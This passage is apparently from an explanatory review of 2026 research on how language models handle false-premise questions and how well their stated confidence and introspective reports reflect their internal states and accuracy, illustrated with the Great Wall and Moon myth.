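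With the probe, both models were more often right when they contested a premise, but they left many more false premises unchallenged. When every question got the instruction, 56% of the premises that Llama contested were false, compared with 75% with the probe. (The paper's claim that the probe "roughly triples" this precision does not match its own table.) For Qwen, the share rose from 49% to 72%.

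The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use, where most questions are sound. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE as a whole have a false premise. At that rate, only half of Llama's objections would be justified with the probe, compared with 30% without it.

A model that contests a false premise must also correct it accurately. Wagner used a language model to compare the replies with CREPE's reference corrections. Under the added instruction, 47% of Llama's replies to false-premise questions and 61% of Qwen's contained a matching correction. When Llama explicitly denied the premise, 53% of its replies matched. Some of the remaining denials contained confident new errors, while others may have been correct but worded too differently to be matched automatically.

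The experiment gives modest support to the routing explanation for false premises. A probe using the models' hidden states separated the questions better than the models did when told to look for false assumptions. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the models had only an instruction. Wagner did not test whether the models would match the probe if the prompt included a few worked examples, or whether a filter using only the question's words would do as well as the probe.

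### How often current models correct false premises

Correction rates differ widely between models and between tests. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the language model that Apple makes available to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, including questions about things that do not exist. It declined to answer or challenged the premise in 30.9% of its replies and gave a confident false answer in the other 69.1%.

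Three other small models answered the same questions. Gemma 3 4B gave a confident false answer to 26.4%, Llama 3.2 3B to 12.7% and Ministral 3B to 7.3%. A false answer counted only if the model also stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, so Ministral did not necessarily correct the other 92.7%. Apple's model states a confidence of about 99 almost every time, so nearly all its false answers would count, while the same answer from a model that stated a confidence of 70 would not. The models also ran on different software, and Apple's had to write its replies in a fixed format.

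Apple's model declined only one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%). Its problem is that it accepts almost everything, the opposite of the problem that Wagner's instruction caused.

Pandey and colleagues reduced the errors without access to the model's internals. They sampled several answers to each question and withheld the answer if the samples disagreed. This cut confident false answers from 75% to 3%. Like other checks that compare samples, this one would probably help less with questions about popular myths than with questions about invented things.

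Larger models reject false premises more often. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the test results that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Mythos Preview honestly rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. Anthropic had made the test harder than in its earlier reports, so readers cannot use these figures to judge whether its models have improved since then. The two higher figures are close to the best score of about 74% on false claims in the December 2025 tests of presupposition strength, although the questions and scoring were different.

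None of these percentages is a good estimate for a myth as widely debunked as the one about the Great Wall. A correction rate is also hard to interpret unless we know how often the model objects to sound questions. With Wagner's instruction, Qwen2.5 7B contested 76% of false premises, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's test, but it objected to most of the questions it was asked.

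## What a model's report of its own confidence shows

Suppose someone asks a model both the recall question and the false-premise question about the Great Wall, then asks which answer it was surer of. It might reply, "I was more certain that the Wall is in China than I was about the Moon." This is a claim about the model's internal state, and it could be true even if nothing in that state caused the model to make it.

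### Three possible sources of the report

The model's report of its confidence could be based on an internal signal, because the report's tokens can attend to the hidden states of the earlier answers.

The model could also be inferring its confidence from the topic's reputation. Nobody disputes which country the Great Wall is in, while the claim that it is visible from the Moon is a well-known misconception. Anyone who knew this could guess which answer a model would be more confident in, without examining its internal state.

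When a model reports its confidence, it could be repeating the way people talk about certainty. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training text includes demonstrations of introspection, which give a model a "playbook" for sounding introspective whether or not it is.

To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change one source and hold the others fixed. The table gives predictions, not results.

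| Change | If the model reads an internal signal | If it infers from reputation | If it repeats familiar phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the internal confidence signal by steering, with the same text | Stated confidence falls | No change | No change |
| Switch to a topic with a different reputation but the same internal confidence | No change | Stated confidence changes | Little change |
| Ask for the reply in the style of a quiz champion or a cautious scholar | No change | No change | Stated confidence changes |

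A model's actual report could combine all three sources. The steering test also needs a control, because the added direction might only make words of doubt more likely. If the steered model expresses less confidence in everything, including answers that someone else gave, the steering has changed its tone rather than its confidence in a particular answer.

Another check is how well an outsider can predict the report from the text alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied this check to an earlier experiment on conflicts between a stored fact and a false one in the prompt, such as Paris and Rome as the capital of France. In that experiment, researchers scored how strongly each model's hidden states favoured the stored fact, sorted the scores into three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Simple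 classifiers that saw only "France" and "Rome", with no access to the models' later layers, scored 50% and 57%.

The comparison shows that the models could have used the names alone, but not that they did, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30. Similarly, a model might be able to give a plausible report of its confidence from the words "Great Wall" and "Moon" alone.

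### Evidence that the model reads an internal signal

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B works out the confidence it states by gathering information from the answer's tokens, storing it at the first position after the answer and retrieving it when someone asks for a rating. The researchers traced this route by blocking attention between positions. The stored state also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities did, so stated confidence did not just reflect how predictable the model's words were.

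This supports the first explanation, but a stored signal can itself depend on the topic's reputation. While answering, a model may register that the topic is well known and later report that as confidence. The report would then come from a real internal state, but that state would be weak evidence of whether this particular answer was right.

### Whether confidence affects the decision to answer

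A confidence signal could exist inside a model and have no effect on what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability it gave that answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They also asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
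2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence on 500 of the questions.
4. They told the model to decline whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second, it declined to answer 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. By declining, it gave 337 fewer correct answers and 229 fewer wrong ones than in the first phase.

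The probability from the first phase strongly predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. Its effect was about ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty, subject matter or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia. This counts against a simple version of the reputation explanation. However, the measure of subject matter captured only 23% of the variation between questions, so it could have missed finer differences in how well known a fact is.

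Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems. Kumaran and colleagues found the steering direction by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over declining with questions where the preference was slight. The direction may therefore represent a readiness to answer. If so, adding it would make the model answer more often. They also estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift of confidence away from the "decline" option and towards the answers. But a model that picks its most probable option declines exactly when "decline" has the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the decision.

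All four models tested gave confidence ratings in words that helped predict when they would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability. However, the ratings were worse than the probabilities at identifying correct answers.

Models also did not apply the thresholds literally. At 80% confidence in an answer, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but the fitted model predicts that it would decline half the time at a threshold of 46%. A model asked to answer only if it is at least 90% sure may therefore not follow that rule exactly.

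### Detecting an error and correcting it

To handle the Moon question well, a model must notice that something is wrong and supply what is right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured both abilities using the model's own answers instead of a user's premise. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct and asked for a second one.

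Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

They compared how well different signals predicted what the model would do with its wrong answers. The probe read the hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to check it. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

| Signal | Whether the model notices its error | Whether a changed answer is correct |
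|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the hidden state after the answer | 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis | 0.61 |

Token probability did no better than chance (0.48) at predicting which errors Gemma would notice. Stated confidence did much better, so it contained information that the probabilities did not. But it was almost useless for predicting whether Gemma's new answer would be right. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was correct only about a third of the time.

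The hidden state contained a little more information about the replacement, though an AUROC of 0.61 is weak and comes from only 856 changed answers. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that the model has some internal measure of whether it can fix an error, which its stated confidence does not reflect.

Another experiment tested whether the model's hidden state just after the answer affects error detection. Replacing the answer's tokens with uninformative averages almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state only at the position after the answer recovered about 74% of that ability. However, erasing the state at that position alone did no harm, apparently because the last token of the answer held much the same information.

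### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that models' stated confidence predicted their later choices better than it predicted whether their answers were correct. If stated confidence estimates the chance of being right, it should predict correctness at least as well as it predicts those choices. Eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

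Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. The gap for stated confidence was about the same size in reasoning models as in the others.

Some gap would be normal even for an honest estimate. A model that wrongly believes the Great Wall myth could truthfully report high confidence and then stand by its answer, so its confidence would match its decision but not the facts. To look for something beyond this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain, using the four models without reasoning. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was correct (0.49).

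That result depends on token probability being a good proxy for the model's evidence. If the model's token probabilities only partly reflect a mistaken belief, the remainder could contain that belief as well as a general readiness to commit.

Hidden states in Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. A probe applied just after the model answered, before any mention of withdrawing the answer, predicted whether the model would later withdraw it with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Steering the model along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it withdrew answers. A model's report of its confidence can therefore match its internal state without reliably indicating whether its answer is correct.

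### When the choice of model matters more than accuracy

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) studied stated confidence in a memory task. In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. In the version for language models, a model either copied a pair of words or received one word and made up the second. It then had to say where the second word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

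In the first experiment, the model judged each word straight away, and correct judgments received higher confidence than incorrect ones. In the second, six models worked through a whole block of word pairs before answering any questions about them, and gave 72,000 confidence ratings in total. These ratings depended mainly on which model gave them. The other models' odds of giving a higher rating ranged from 0.44 to 17.85 times those of the smallest Gemma model.

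Confidence did not clearly differ between correct and incorrect judgments once the analysis accounted for the model and the conditions (p = 0.063). Within the same conversation, the average difference was 0.001 points on the six-point scale, because two small effects cancelled out. Confidence in correct judgments was 0.06 points higher than in incorrect ones when the model got no feedback, and 0.06 points lower when it did.

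Part of the explanation may be that the task was too hard. Without feedback, most of the models could barely tell the two sources apart, so their correct judgments were largely luck, which a confidence rating can't predict. Llama 3.3 70B's results are more informative because it could do the task. With feedback and the shorter blocks, it got better at identifying the source, but it gave correct judgments higher confidence than incorrect ones only 34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

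Ranjan and colleagues caution that word pairs are a minimal test and may not represent factual content. They tested only two families of models and did not examine hidden states. The spread between models still matters when comparing replies. If one model gives 95% for its answer about the Wall and another gives 80%, the difference may only reflect how each uses the scale.

### Experiments on introspection

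In work that Anthropic first released in 2025, Lindsey tested more directly whether a model can report its internal state. The method was concept injection, a form of steering. The researcher records the hidden state that a word such as "bread" produces, subtracts the average for other words and adds the result to the model's hidden states during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that someone may have injected a thought and asks whether it detects one.

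When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one.

Most attempts failed. In one case, the model denied detecting a concept that had affected its wording. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

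Lindsey counts a model's report as genuine only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, gets its information from inside the model and draws on an internal representation of that state. The experiments gave only indirect evidence for the last condition. Lindsey also calls models' ability to make such reports highly unreliable, and says that models may invent the details they add and that injection is unlike anything that happens in ordinary use.

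*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later found this ability in open models, where it seems to come from training after the initial stage. Without that later training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The chat version made no false claims and detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. Removing the direction that makes it refuse requests raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the false claim rate to 7.3%. A model may therefore have information about its state that its training discourages it from reporting.

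A less interesting explanation is that an injection makes a model say "yes" to everything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found in 4,000 runs that injections shifted answers toward "yes" on all yes-or-no questions. Lindsey had found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions in Opus 4.1, so the explanation may hold for only some models.

Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model might detect only that something is unusual, without detecting that the disturbance is internal. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its hidden states. Four open models often reported these prompts as injections, even when told to distinguish the two.

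None of these experiments injected confidence and then asked the model to report its confidence about a false premise. A model's ability to detect "bread" does not show that it can compare how sure it was about China and the Moon. The work on stored confidence is more relevant because it concerns a signal that models use when they rate an answer.

### How much weight to give a report

These reports contain usable information, which is a reason to trust them somewhat. In the error-detection experiment, stated confidence separated right trivia answers from wrong ones about as well as token probability did (AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76, respectively). For reasoning models, stated confidence did better than the available probabilities in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make.

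A model's doubt about its own answer deserves more weight than its approval. Based on the published rates, the chance that one of Gemma's trivia answers was right rose from 75.5% to about 82% when Gemma approved it, and fell to roughly 16% when Gemma rejected it. Approval added little information because Gemma also approved most of its wrong answers.

The case against relying on a model's reported confidence is strongest for popular myths, which can resemble known facts inside the model. Better introspection would not solve this, because a model that mistakes a myth for a fact would accurately report misplaced confidence. None of the 2026 experiments on stated confidence used false-premise questions. In earlier studies, models did poorly when researchers asked them directly whether a premise was false.

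A model's report such as "I was more certain about China" is reasonable evidence of which answer it would maintain. It is weaker evidence of which answer is right, and very weak evidence of how the model reached either answer.

### What a useful report would separate

A single confidence figure for a reply to the Moon question combines at least three judgments: whether the premise is false, whether the model's correction is right, and whether its explanation is right. A model can be confident that Yang Liwei did not fly in 1993 but uncertain whether the true year was 2003. In the trivia results, Gemma's confidence helped to predict whether it would detect an error but not whether its replacement answer would be correct.

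A reply that keeps them separate might read:

> I'm very confident that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, so that part of the question is mistaken. I'm fairly confident that people generally can't see it with the naked eye even from low Earth orbit, though a few astronauts have reported sightings, which are disputed. The main reason is that the Wall is too narrow. It is usually less than 6 metres wide, while from the Moon the eye can only separate features about 100 kilometres apart. I'm very confident that width is the problem but less sure of the exact figures, which depend on eyesight and the stretch of wall.

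Each confidence level in the reply applies to a claim that a reader can check, rather than to events inside the model, which are hidden from the reader.

Numbers would make the separation clearer still. Suppose the model gave 99% for the false premise, 90% for the correction and 80% for the explanation (invented figures). The chance that all three are right can be no higher than 80%, and would be about 71% if they were independent:

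0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.71

If a model reported only the 71% figure, the Moon claim would sound open to doubt, when nearly all the uncertainty concerned the details. Reporting only the 99% figure would suggest it was equally sure of its figures for the Wall's width and the limits of eyesight.

Developers would need to test each figure separately. They could check the first by asking the model equal numbers of questions with true and false premises, and the other two by grading its corrections and explanations against reliable sources. Without such tests, a model could learn to give three percentages that are no more informative than one.
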